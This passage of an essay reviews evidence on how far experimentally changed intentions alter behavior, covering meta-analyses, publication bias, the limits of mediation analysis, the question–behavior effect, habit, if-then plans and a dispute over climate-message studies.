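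Research on persuasion has found similar results. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) pooled 702 experiments on messages that fit the audience's motives, such as an appeal to friendship for someone who cares most about company. Conner and Norman give the results as correlations of .21 for attitudes, .19 for intentions and .18 for directly observed behavior. The effects on intentions and behavior are almost the same, at about 0.39 and 0.37 on the *d* scale. Direct observation makes it less likely that participants were reporting what the researchers wanted to hear.

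Campaign designers want to know which version of a message will change behavior most, but measuring behavior is slow and expensive. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined whether they could ask about intentions instead. It covered 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and compared, within each study, how much better one version did than another on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The advantage was very similar on all three, and the results for intentions were an especially good guide to the results for behavior.

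This is evidence against a large gap between changes in intention and changes in behavior. If only half of any change in intention carried over to behavior, a message that beat another by 0.20 on intention should beat it by only about 0.10 on behavior.

But O'Keefe compares one message with another, whereas most of the trials in the other reviews compare a treatment with no treatment. Conner and Norman summarize his result as showing that messages have similar effects on attitudes, intentions and behavior, which is broader than what he tested. One message could outperform another by the same margin on intentions and behavior, and still change intentions far more than behavior when compared with no message.

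The differences between message versions are also small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, found a typical advantage of about *r* = .10, or *d* = 0.20, and the version that was better on average was not reliably better in a new study. When two messages differ only slightly in their effect on intention, a similarly small difference in behavior is not very surprising.

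### Unpublished trials

All of these averages depend on which trials are published. Researchers and journals tend to prefer significant results, so trials that found no significant effect are more likely to go unpublished. This publication bias makes the published average too high.

McDermott and colleagues searched a database of dissertations for unpublished work and found two of their 25 reports there, too few to show whether effects are smaller in unpublished trials. During screening they excluded 22 reports whose researchers had made the right comparisons but had not reported the results. Some of those results may have been disappointing, but we can't tell from the reports.

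The evidence is firmer on a related question, whether merely asking people about their intentions changes what they do. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 116 tests with nearly 55,000 participants, found an effect of *d* = 0.24. The paper includes a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision, to check for missing studies. Large studies should cluster around the true effect, with small ones scattered evenly to both sides. Instead, the small studies leaned toward large effects, as they would if small studies with weak results had never been published.

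The meta-analysis used a method called trim and fill to estimate what was missing, adding imaginary studies until the two sides of the funnel plot matched and then recalculating the average. Adding 18 studies lowered the average to 0.15, a drop of more than a third. The same proportional drop would take the 2006 effect on behavior from 0.36 to a little over 0.2. That is only an illustration, because trials that set out to change intentions may have a different publication record. A lopsided funnel plot can also have causes other than missing studies, such as small studies giving people more attention.

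The question-asking effect probably does not distort the intention trials much, because the treatment and control groups usually answer the same questions.

Publication bias and the filter can bias the gap in opposite directions. The filter makes the change in intention look too large, which widens the gap. But a trial that changes intentions without changing behavior may be harder to publish, because it failed on the outcome most readers care about. If such trials are missing, the average effect on behavior is too high and the gap looks too narrow. To separate the two biases, a reviewer would need preregistered trials that reported both results whatever they were.

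## Checking whether the change in intention did the work

Filters and unpublished trials affect the size of the averages, but even a trial without these problems can leave open whether the change in intention changed the behavior. Random assignment shows that the treatment changed the behavior. Attributing that effect to intention requires assuming that the treatment affected behavior only by changing intentions, and few treatments in this literature seem to meet that assumption.

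### Treatments that do more than one thing

For example, some of the people who exercise more after reading the leaflet that mentions the pool's opening hours may have meant to swim for years and only needed to know the hours. The averages for the two groups could look the same whether the arguments or the opening hours led people to exercise more.

Incentives have the same fault, since a payment for each gym visit also covers the bus fare. Skills training is even harder to interpret. A course in cooking vegetables makes people more confident, which strengthens their intention to eat vegetables, but it also teaches them to cook. The reasoned-action theories themselves imply that this added skill matters, because it gives people more control over the behavior. Conner and Norman suggest greater self-efficacy as one way the treatments in the 2006 meta-analysis may have changed behavior apart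 from any change in intentions.

The philosopher James Woodward, who defends an "interventionist" theory of causation, has set out what a clean test would need. For the leaflet to count as an intervention on intention with respect to exercise, it has to meet four conditions:

- It changes people's intentions.
- While it is in force, it alone determines how strong those intentions are, so parks, habits and friends no longer affect them.
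- It affects exercise, if at all, only through intentions.
- It is unrelated to anything else that affects exercise by another path.

The manipulation check tests the first condition, and random assignment ensures the fourth on average. The second almost never holds, because a leaflet only nudges an intention that many other things also influence. Philosophers call such an intervention "soft", and they call a treatment that breaks the third condition "fat-handed", because it changes other causes of the behavior along with the intention.

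Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions in psychology are likely to be both soft and fat-handed, and that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Softness alone is the smaller problem. If the leaflet only nudged intentions and affected exercise in no other way, an experimenter could fairly estimate the effect of intention by dividing the change in exercise by the change in intention. Economists call this method instrumental variables. It fails if the leaflet affects exercise by another route, because the estimate then includes the timetable's effect as well as that of intention.

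Eronen adds that experimenters can realistically hold other causes fixed only for groups, and that we can't draw conclusions about any one member from a finding about the group. For example, the binge-drinking messages at Sheffield lowered average drinking, but some students may have drunk more because of them.

Even a treatment that acts only through intention can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) points out that a patient can reach the same total with different amounts of each, so "raise total cholesterol to this level" doesn't describe one treatment with one effect. A score of 6 out of 7 on an intention scale may be like that. One woman circles 6 because she enjoys running and another because her doctor frightened her. According to Conner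 and Norman, intentions based on a person's own attitudes predict behavior better than intentions based on other people's wishes. Two treatments that act only through intention could therefore raise the score equally but have different effects on exercise.

### The 15 trials that barely changed intentions

The 15 trials that failed the filter in Webb and Sheeran's review allow a rough check of whether treatments also changed behavior by routes other than intentions. Their effect on behavior was 0.20, significantly smaller than the 0.36 in the 47 trials that passed, so trials that changed intentions did change behavior more. But intentions changed by only 0.07 in the 15 trials, which should have produced almost no change in behavior if treatments worked only through intentions.

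The ratio of 0.55 for the 47 successful trials (0.36 / 0.66) credits intention with the whole effect on behavior. One can instead use the 15 trials as a baseline that shows what treatments do when they leave intentions nearly alone, and subtract it:

(0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.07) = 0.16 / 0.59 = 0.27

On this estimate, a change in intention of one standard deviation changes behavior by about a quarter of a standard deviation, half as much as the first ratio implies. On the same line, the effect on behavior is about 0.18 when intentions don't change. So of the 0.36 effect on behavior in the successful trials, about 0.18 would have come through intention and 0.18 in other ways.

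The second ratio is only an illustration, because nobody randomly assigned treatments to the two sets of trials. The 15 may have covered different behaviors or used different techniques from the 47. If many of the 15 used planning exercises, for example, their effects on behavior through routes other than intention were unusually strong. The baseline of 0.20 would then be too high for the 47, and the ratio of 0.27 too low. But the 47 may have changed intentions more because their programs were more intensive overall, in which case the baseline is too low for them and 0.27 is too high.

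Chance also affected which trials passed the filter, because a trial was more likely to pass if its treatment group happened to contain keener people. Some of the difference between the two sets therefore reflects the correlation that the surveys found, rather than an effect of any treatment.

### What a mediation analysis assumes

Webb and Sheeran used a mediation analysis to find that intention accounted for only part of the effect. This analysis divides a treatment's total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through the mediator (here, intention), and a direct effect, which is the rest.

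For the leaflet, the analyst first measures the difference *a* between the two groups' intentions. Then, among people who had the same treatment, she estimates *b*, how much more they exercise for each extra unit of intention. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, and the direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect.

Random assignment supports a causal reading of *a* and the total effect, but not of *b*, because nobody randomly assigned intentions within each group. *b* is still a correlation like the one in the surveys, but measured inside a trial. The result depends heavily on *b*, so the table applies the calculation to the 2006 averages (0.66 for intention, 0.36 for behavior) with three values of *b* from the surveys: the partial correlation that controls for past behavior, the average correlation in Conner and Norman's review, and the older, higher average.

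| Assumed *b* | Effect through intention | Effect by other routes | Share through intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| .22 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 40% |
| .42 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 77% |
| .53 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 97% |

The randomized results are the same in every row, so whether a researcher concludes that the change in intention caused most of the change in behavior depends almost entirely on the non-experimental part of the analysis.

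The analysis can go badly wrong when something unmeasured affects both intention and behavior. Suppose that intentions have no effect on exercise, but people with free evenings both form stronger intentions and exercise more, so that intention and exercise correlate at .40 within the leaflet group and within the control group. The leaflet raises intentions by 0.66, and its pool timetable separately raises exercise by 0.36. The analyst calculates an indirect effect of 0.66 × .40 = 0.26 and reports that intention explains nearly three-quarters of the leaflet's effect, when it actually explains none. Random assignment made free evenings equally common in the two groups, but not among people with strong and weak intentions within each group.

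Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warned psychologists that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased, and that even experiments can't remove some sources of bias. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* adds that identifying a causal mechanism requires strong assumptions that the data cannot test. It recommends a sensitivity analysis, which measures how far an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. If intention and exercise correlate at .42 within groups, a hidden variable that correlated at .65 with each could produce the whole correlation (.65 × .65 = .42). A reader can then judge whether such a variable is plausible. A long-standing exercise habit might correlate almost that strongly with both.

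The standard method also assumes that intention has the same effect on behavior in both groups. *Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) illustrates this kind of assumption with families who move to a richer neighborhood. Moving may reduce depression by reducing exposure to violence, and to estimate this, the method multiplies the effect of moving on exposure by the effect of exposure on depression. It works poorly if the effect of exposure differs between people who moved and people who stayed. A leaflet with a timetable could easily create the same problem, since an intention to swim is more likely to lead to swimming if the person knows when the pool is open.

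Measurement error can also make intention look less important than it is. If the whole effect ran through intention, but the questionnaire measured intention with a reliability of .70 (meaning that 70% of the variance in people's answers reflects real differences and the rest is noise), the analysis would attribute only about 70% of the effect to intention and report the rest as direct. Webb and Sheeran found that intention explained only part of the effect, but noise in the questionnaires may account for some of the remainder. The 15 trials are better evidence of other routes, because that comparison doesn't use *b*.

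*The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, the 2016 review by Sheeran's team, analyzed 204 experimental tests. In its mediation analysis, changes in intention accounted for part of the effect of changed attitudes on behavior, but a significant direct effect remained. Conner and Norman take this direct effect as a sign that attitudes also influence behavior by less deliberate routes. They may be right, but a noisy measure of intention would also leave a direct effect.

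### Designs that give better evidence

The obvious remedy is to randomize the mediator, intention, as well. One experiment assigns people to receive the leaflet or nothing and measures their intentions. A second assigns people to have stronger or weaker intentions and measures how much they exercise. Bullock and colleagues call the move toward experiments on mediators a step in the right direction, but the second experiment is hard to carry out because nobody can set an intention directly. The experimenter has to use another treatment, such as having people sign a contract to exercise, and people who have signed may turn up because they would be embarrassed not to.

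Even if she finds a clean treatment, she can go wrong by multiplying its average effect on intentions by the average effect of intentions on behavior. Suppose half of the participants work two jobs. The leaflet raises their intentions by one point, but they have no time to exercise more. The other half have free time and would exercise once more a week for each extra point of intention, but the leaflet doesn't raise their intentions, which are already as strong as it could make them. On average, the leaflet raises intentions by half a point, and an extra point adds half a session a week. The product is a quarter of a session a week, yet the leaflet hasn't added any exercise by changing anyone's intentions.

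Researchers can also use several treatments that have little in common except that each strengthens the intention, such as a message, a signed contract and an exercise in imagining future regret. All three have side effects, but probably different ones. If the treatments change behavior only by changing intention, the change in behavior divided by the change in intention should be about the same for all three. If the ratio is 1.2 for the contract and 0.4 for the others, the contract probably affects behavior in some other way as well.

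McDermott and colleagues' review of exercise and diet trials allows a crude version of this test. The ratio was 0.47 for treatments that gave information about general consequences and 0.78 for those that didn't. It was 1.16 for treatments that had people plan for relapses and 0.51 for those that didn't. These differences suggest more than one mediator, but they come from separate trials with different participants. A convincing test would randomly assign people to the different treatments within one trial. Even then, matching ratios could mislead if every treatment also raised people's confidence in proportion to their intentions. Adding a treatment that raises confidence without changing intentions would help.

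An experimenter who suspects that a treatment changes behavior by some route other than intention can try to block that route. She can give the pool timetable to the control group too, so that only the arguments differ. In the Sheffield trial, where the messages changed students' beliefs about how many of their peers binge drink, the researchers could have told every student the true figure. To test incentives, an experimenter could promise a group of people a payment for each gym visit, measure their intentions, and then tell a random half of the group that they will get the money whether they go or not. If that half still go more often than people who were never promised anything, the payment for each visit can't be the reason.

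A researcher can also try to keep intention from rising by recruiting people who already rate theirs 7 out of 7. The treatment can't raise their scores, so any effect on their behavior must come from something the score doesn't capture. But people who give the same rating may differ in determination, and the treatment may have made some of them more determined.

All of these designs need more participants than a simple two-group trial, and some need several times as many. Anyone who retrains a language model to endorse a value will also need designs like these to find out whether the endorsement changed its behavior.

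### When asking about an intention changes the behavior

Measuring intentions as a manipulation check can itself change behavior. Chantelle Wood and colleagues, in their meta-analysis *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, describe a study in which asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the rate of exercise they reported two months later from 14% to 26%. Psychologists call this the question–behavior effect. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for easy and socially desirable behaviors, and in samples of students. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, combined 96 studies that compared people who answered questions with people who were not assessed. The average effect was smaller (*g* = 0.14, where *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples), and it varied with the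 studies' risk of bias.

Researchers disagree about why asking people about a behavior can change it. A question may bring an existing attitude to mind, making the person more likely to act on it. It may remind her of a gap between what she thinks she should do and what she has done, which she then acts to close. Or she may imagine the behavior while answering, which makes it come more easily later. Wood and colleagues tested these explanations, mostly with indirect measures such as independent ratings of how people were likely to feel about each behavior, and found little support for any of them. The first also doesn't easily explain why some studies have found effects 12 months after the questions, when an attitude would no longer be fresh in mind. And a question may sometimes prompt a person to decide something she hadn't thought about, in which case the effect would be an example of intention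 causing behavior.

Asking both groups the same questions cancels out the effect of being asked only if that effect is the same size in both groups, and it may not be. Some studies have found that asking about a behavior increases it more among people who view it favorably, and can even decrease it among people who view it unfavorably. A persuasive message makes people view the behavior more favorably, so asking about intentions straight afterwards could increase the behavior more in the message group than in the control group. Researchers would then attribute to the message alone an effect that the message and the questionnaire produced together.

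Researchers can test for this with the Solomon four-group design. Half of the participants get the message and half don't. In each of these two groups, a random half answers the intention questions. The table shows invented results, in exercise sessions per week.

| | No questions | Intention questions |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Message | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The message added 0.5 sessions a week among people who answered the questions, but only 0.2 among those who didn't. A trial in which everyone answered the questions would report 0.5, and a health service that then mailed out the message without a questionnaire would see a smaller effect. The Sheffield trial was of this type, since all eight groups rated their intentions.

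This design needs many participants, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many as detecting a single effect of the same size. Researchers can use fewer by asking a random subset of each group about their intentions and measuring behavior in everyone. The subset shows whether the treatment changed intentions, and the rest show how it affects behavior when people aren't asked about their intentions.

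The behavior data should cover everyone assigned to a group, including people who ignored the questionnaire. Field studies of the question–behavior effect often measure the behavior of the whole sample, whether or not people returned the questionnaire. People who return a questionnaire about cancer screening are probably more interested in screening than people who throw it away, so counting only those who return it would undo the random assignment.

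### Whether conscious intentions cause action

Psychologists have used similar experiments in an older dispute about whether conscious thoughts affect behavior at all. In 1874 Thomas Huxley compared conscious thought to the steam whistle on a locomotive, which reveals something about what the engine is doing but doesn't help move the train. Some modern psychologists agree. In *From Conscious Thought to Automatic Action*, Martiny-Huenger and colleagues (2017) write that evidence from neuroscience is largely incompatible with the everyday view that the mind selects an action and makes the body perform it.

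The best-known evidence comes from Benjamin Libet. His participants watched a precise clock and noted when they decided to move a finger. Their brain activity rose sharply before that moment, and several psychologists concluded that the decision came too late to cause the movement.

Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs (2011) reject that inference in *Do Conscious Thoughts Cause Behavior?*, citing a comparison by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Someone lights a fuse with a match, and the fuse sets off a bomb. The match came first, but the fuse still helped cause the explosion. In the same way, earlier brain activity may cause a decision that then causes the movement. Their later chapter, *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (2015), adds that an arbitrary finger movement is a poor guide to most human actions, which people often plan and usually find meaningful.

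For their positive case, they collected experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to think about a particular thing and others to think about something else or nothing in particular, and then measured behavior. If conscious thoughts were only a by-product of the processes that cause behavior, they argue, changing the thoughts should not change the behavior.

Some of their strongest examples, which Mele also uses, involve implementation intentions, the if-then plans that the Sheffield students wrote. In one study, all the women had the goal of examining their own breasts, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to make a specific plan. All the women assigned to plan reported examining their breasts, compared with about half of the others. The goal can't explain this difference, because both groups had it. In another study, a talk urging people to exercise vigorously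 raised the rate of exercise only slightly, while forming a plan more than doubled it. The results at Sheffield were less impressive, but Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with over 8,000 participants, that found an average effect of *d* = 0.65.

The skeptic can reply that these treatments are fat-handed too. A woman who thinks "if I am in the shower on Sunday, I will check" forms a conscious plan, but she also stores a link between the shower and the check. Gollwitzer and Oettingen themselves describe such plans as handing control over to the situation. The stored link alone might cause her to check on Sunday, and might have done so even if she had never been aware of forming it.

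Baumeister and colleagues accept that a treatment aimed at conscious thoughts may also change unconscious processes. They left out experiments in which people sat in front of a mirror, because the mirror might work without conscious thought. They kept treatments that used full sentences, because research suggests that people can take in single words unconsciously but can't understand sentences that way. They also cite an experiment that compared planning with training that directly strengthened the link between the cue and the behavior. Both worked at first, but after a week planning was better at maintaining the behavior. This makes it less likely that the stored link explains all of planning's effect. It doesn't show that awareness explains the rest, since people who plan may store more than people who only train the link.

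Another kind of evidence comes from keeping the conscious mind busy. In one cited experiment, people chose safer options when a decision was described in terms of losses, but not when they had to do a demanding mental task at the same time. This suggests that the effect depends on conscious thought, if a demanding task interferes mainly with conscious thought and leaves unconscious processes alone.

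Experiments like these can help test whether a separate, unconscious process drives the behavior, but not whether conscious experience adds anything to the brain activity underlying it. An experimenter can't change what a person consciously intends while keeping her brain state fixed, so no behavioral result could separate their effects. Baumeister and colleagues accept that the immediate causes of muscle movements are neurons firing, which is unconscious, and ask only whether conscious thought is a necessary step earlier in the causal chain.

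The intention trials don't depend on how that dispute ends. For the reasoned-action theories to be right, a decision to exercise must make exercise more likely, and that could be true even if the experience of deciding contributes nothing.

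## Why behavior changes less than intention

In the 47 trials that Webb and Sheeran pooled, behavior changed about half as much as intention. The survey correlations predict a shortfall of roughly that size even if intention causes behavior. But the shortfall is much larger for some behaviors and people than for others, and psychologists have looked for the conditions that make it larger. Most of their evidence comes from surveys, which show where intention predicts behavior well or badly. Only a few findings come from trials that changed intentions and compared the results under different conditions.

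### People who intend to act and don't

A person can intend to act and not do it, or act without having intended to, and a correlation doesn't distinguish between the two. Orbell and Sheeran separated these cases in 1998 by sorting people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did, as Prestwich et al. describe.

*How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (Rhodes and de Bruijn, 2013) pooled 10 exercise studies that allow this breakdown, with 3,899 participants. It set the cut-off at the amount of exercise that public health guidelines recommend.

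| | Exercised | Did not exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to exercise | 42% | 36% |
| Did not intend to | 2% | 21% |

Of every 44 people who exercised, 42 had intended to. But of every 78 people who intended to exercise, 36 (46%) did not. The paper's abstract gives this gap as 46% in one place and 48% in another. The figures in the table, which add up to 101% because of rounding, support 46%. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people act on their intentions about half of the time. They call people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers" and attribute the intention–behavior gap mainly to them.

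The correlation between intending and exercising in this table is about .38, close to the survey average of .42. A moderate correlation can hide a lopsided pattern like this one, in which people rarely exercised this much without intending to, but many who intended to did not.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much persuasion can change behavior. Suppose a campaign persuades ten people to start intending to exercise. If they exercise at the same rate as others who intend to, about five will exercise, and about one would have done so anyway. The campaign has changed ten people's intentions but the behavior of only four or five. This assumes that intention causes the whole difference between the two rows. It also assumes that newly persuaded people follow through as often as people who made up their own minds, though they may well do so less often.

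### How and when researchers measure behavior

Some of the gap could come from poor measurement. Webb and Sheeran found that treatments that changed intentions typically had larger effects on objective measures of behavior, such as attendance records, than on people's own reports of what they did.

Surveys show the opposite pattern. A review cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) found that intention and perceived control together explained 31% of the variance in self-reported behavior but only 20% in objectively measured behavior. For exercise, the figures were 26% and 12%.

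The two patterns are compatible. In a survey, a woman who likes to think of herself as active may overstate both her intention and her exercise, which makes the two answers agree. In a trial, random assignment cancels this exaggeration out of the comparison between groups, but ordinary lapses of memory still widen the spread of the answers, which lowers *d*. The trials with objective records may also have studied behaviors that are easier to change, such as turning up for a single appointment. Either way, Webb and Sheeran's result makes it less likely that the effect on behavior came from participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because self-reports would then show the larger effects.

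Random measurement error is unlikely to explain much of the gap. It multiplies *d* by the square root of the measure's reliability, so a true effect of 0.66 on behavior would appear as 0.36 only if the measure of behavior had a reliability of about .30. This assumes that intention was measured perfectly. If the intention questions had a reliability of .70, the measure of behavior would need a reliability of about .21. In one of the survey reviews that Conner and Norman cite, correcting for measurement error raised the correlation only from .40 to .43.

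Mismatched questions may distort the results more. Some exercise studies ask whether people intend to meet a guideline, such as five sessions a week of at least 20 minutes, but then measure behavior as estimated total energy spent. A woman who intends to do five sessions but goes for two very long runs will score high on energy even though she fell three sessions short.

Webb and Sheeran found larger effects on behavior in trials that followed people for up to 11.5 weeks than in trials with longer follow-ups. In Sheffield's binge-drinking trial, however, the difference in drinking between the groups grew from one month to six, though dropout may explain the increase. If effects do usually fade, the intention may fade first, or people may keep it and run into obstacles.

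### Control over the behavior

In Webb and Sheeran's trials, treatments that changed intentions had larger effects on behavior when participants had more control over it. This supports the reasoned-action theories' claim that control matters.

The surveys give weaker support. Conner and Norman cite an analysis of 36 tests that estimated how much behavior rises for each unit of intention. The slope was 0.56 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.66) for people who felt they had a lot of control, 0.49 for those who felt they had an average amount, and 0.42 (0.30 to 0.55) for those who felt they had little. The slope was about a quarter smaller for the last group than for the first, but the uncertainty was considerable. In an older review, only 9 of 19 studies found a significant difference.

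Sheeran and Webb suggest that perceived control gives inconsistent results because people generally overestimate how difficult behaviors are. Conner and Norman cite the same article for the opposite explanation, that people underestimate the difficulty of hard behaviors. Both errors could occur, since someone might overestimate how hard it is to go to a dental appointment and underestimate how hard it is to keep to a diet. Either error would make perceived control a poor measure of actual control.

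*What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Seyar, 2022) reviewed 129 studies and found that perceived control affected how closely exercise followed intention. It found no evidence that physical capability, or social and environmental opportunity, had an effect, though these measure people's circumstances more directly. Perhaps people who feel capable try harder, in which case perceived control partly measures motivation. The review does classify it as motivation. The evidence on poverty is mixed. Several studies have found that people in deprived circumstances act on their intentions less often, perhaps because the same goal takes them more time and effort. But among the exercise studies, only one of five tests found this for income, and two of four for education.

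People also intend to do more than they can manage. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which undergraduates underestimated how long their coursework would take. But in other experiments, people with optimistic goals put in more effort and performed better than people with realistic ones. A runner who plans five runs a week and completes three falls short of her intention, but she runs more than one who plans two and completes both. A treatment that narrowed the gap between intention and behavior by making people's intentions more modest could leave them exercising less.

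### Habit

Webb and Sheeran found that changing intentions had less effect on behavior under conditions that favor habit, which usually means that people perform the behavior often and in the same setting. A man who has smoked with his morning coffee for twenty years may sincerely decide to stop, but the coffee will still prompt him to light up. According to Conner and Norman, the 2016 review by Sheeran's team similarly found that treatments that changed attitudes had smaller effects on frequent behaviors, such as choosing what to eat, than on rare ones, such as cancer screening.

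In surveys, experience with a behavior doesn't always weaken the link between intention and behavior. In 7 of 14 tests on exercise, intention predicted behavior less well among people with more past exercise or stronger habits, while in 4 it predicted behavior better. Sheeran and colleagues explained the inconsistency by proposing that the link strengthens with experience and then weakens, in an upside-down U. Over a few months at the gym, a beginner learns what she enjoys and can fit in, so her intentions settle and her behavior follows them more closely. After some years she goes without deciding to, and her stated intention predicts her behavior less well.

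If the curve also applies to intentions that a treatment has changed, the same leaflet could have a larger effect on people with some experience than on complete beginners or people with fixed routines. The trial's average effect would then not describe any of these groups well.

### Intentions that change before the moment of action

A person may also change her mind. In seven studies of exercise, Conner and Godin (2007) compared people whose intentions stayed much the same between two questionnaires with people whose intentions shifted. Intention correlated with behavior at *r* = .60 (36% of variance shared) when it was stable and *r* = .27 (7%) when it was unstable. Stability was also one of the most consistent moderators in the review by Rhodes and colleagues, with a significant effect in 10 of 13 tests. In a study of healthy eating, intentions that had stayed stable for six months still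 predicted behavior better than less stable ones six years later.

Behavior changes less than intention partly because people's intentions can change after they are measured. If a woman intends in January to exercise, gives up the idea in February and doesn't exercise in March, her behavior matches her latest intention but not the one she reported in January. Researchers often measure intentions right after the treatment and behavior weeks later. Suppose the average effect on intentions had fallen from 0.66 to 0.50 by the time people had to act. The effect on behavior would then be 72% of the effect on intention, compared with 55% using the earlier figure. At Sheffield, the difference between the groups' intentions fell by about a fifth, from 0.59 points right after the messages to 0.47 six months later.

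Stable intentions may also be a sign of a regular life or years of exercising, and a survey can't easily tell these apart. Sheeran and Abraham found that stability fully explained why several other conditions, including past behavior, certainty and anticipated regret, seemed to strengthen the link between intention and behavior. Stable intentions could therefore be partly a result of having done the behavior before.

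Work on regret comes closer to an experiment. Sandberg and Conner found that asking people whether they would regret not acting made their intentions better predictors of their objectively measured use of a sports center. They found the same for attendance at cervical screening, but only when the regret question came before the intention question. This suggests that thinking about regret affected how people formed the intention.

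Some people keep the intention but forget to act on it. In an experiment by Einstein and colleagues, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People may also miss an earlier step that the action depends on. For example, someone may fully intend to use a condom but not have bought any.

### Competing goals

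An exercise questionnaire measures people's intention to exercise but not their competing intentions. A father who circles "likely" may also intend to be home for dinner and finish a report the same evening. In 6 of 9 tests on exercise, intentions predicted behavior less well when people had conflicting goals.

Situations can bring up a competing goal without the person noticing. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, prompting participants with the goal of moving fast made them less likely to carry out their intention to drive safely. This may help explain why Webb and Sheeran found that changing intentions had smaller effects on health-risk behaviors than on health-promoting ones. Many risky behaviors are reactions to what other people are doing. For example, a student who has decided not to binge drink may do so anyway when her friends buy a round.

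The evidence on goal priority is stronger, because Conner and his colleagues manipulated priority as well as measuring it. When they led people to prioritize exercise, intention and exercise became more closely related, whether exercise was self-reported or measured objectively. In a later study, people prioritized one or two of several behaviors they already intended to perform. They did more of those and no less of the others. If time and effort were the main limits, the other behaviors would probably have declined, so part of the benefit may have come from attention or memory.

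Competing goals and changes of mind may also explain why people are more likely to act on strong intentions. Conner and colleagues tracked eight Covid-19 precautions, such as wearing a mask in public, over two months. People acted more on stronger intentions, meaning those that were more certain, more important to them and better thought through. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how stable the intentions were, how much priority people gave them and how much they conflicted with other intentions.

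### If-then plans

If many people fail to act because they forget or miss the moment, deciding in advance when to act should help. Implementation intentions, the if-then plans that the Sheffield students wrote, do this by tying an action to a situation. *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) reports an average effect of 0.65 for such plans, nearly twice the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran found for changing intentions.

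Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, point out that in most of the 94 studies the control group had formed the same goal without the plan. The 0.65 therefore mostly measures what the plan added.

In one experiment, all participants formed the goal of collecting a food coupon on the way from the laboratory to the cafeteria, and some also planned when, where and how they would do it. Before leaving, everyone had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Five of the words described the place and moment in the plan. The planners recognized these words faster, and 80% of them collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. Differences in recognition speed statistically accounted for the effect of planning, which fits the idea that a plan makes the right moment easier to notice.

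Planners might simply have become more familiar with the words. Another experiment controlled for this by having the control group study a meaningless word, "avenda", for 30 seconds, while the planners decided to press a button especially fast whenever they saw it. Both groups had the goal of responding quickly and correctly. The planners still found "avenda" faster in puzzles afterwards. Wieber and colleagues conclude that planning also strengthens the link between cue and response.

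Planning seems to change behavior without strengthening intentions much. In the review by Steinmetz and colleagues, planning treatments changed intentions by only 0.10. Webb and Sheeran reported a larger change in intentions, but they included only trials that had significantly changed them.

Intention still matters, because an if-then plan depends on the person having the goal. Someone who doesn't want to swim gains little from deciding when to do it. A plan is also an intention in the ordinary sense, since it is an instruction to oneself. Making a plan changes what the person has decided, but a scale from "unlikely" to "likely" records only how firmly she has decided it. A researcher who used that scale as her manipulation check could conclude that a planning treatment had failed when it had changed the participants' decisions in a way that mattered.

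The average of 0.65 may also be too optimistic about ordinary life, because a number of the experiments used short laboratory tasks.

Keeping track of one's progress also helps. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 138 treatments that prompted people to monitor themselves, for example with a food diary. People monitored their progress far more often (*d* = 1.98), but their behavior changed only a fifth as much (*d* = 0.40). Effects were larger when people wrote their progress down or made it public. The large gap between a psychological cause and its effect is therefore not unique to intentions, since it also appears with monitoring, which happens closer to the behavior.

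Survey data suggest that planning and monitoring are part of how intentions lead to behavior. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise and found that planning and "action control" (self-monitoring and effort) formed a statistical chain between intention and behavior. But action control alone accounted for only about 13% of the effect, and the data are correlational.

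### The dispute over climate messages

Psychologists disagree about whether the gap is large enough to make intentions a poor outcome for experiments to measure. In 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an exchange about *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues. They had tested many messages on nearly 8,000 people online and measured whether participants intended to share climate information and to do things such as drive less or volunteer, but not whether they followed through.

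Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, object that such a study can't show which messages change behavior. They argue that intentions explain only 18 to 28% of the variance in behavior, and that the gap between intention and behavior looks wider for climate action. In one study, only 12.8% of the households that intended to protect themselves against heat did so. Of almost 16,000 young people, 52% said they would take part in protests, but Dablander and colleagues estimate from their own experience that attendance is at least a thousand times smaller.

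Dablander and colleagues' more important argument is that even if people with stronger intentions acted more, the message with the largest effect on intentions might not have the largest effect on behavior. That would require the two effects to rise and fall together across messages, which they say nobody has established. They doubt that anyone will, because agreeing with a statement about protesting is much easier than protesting.

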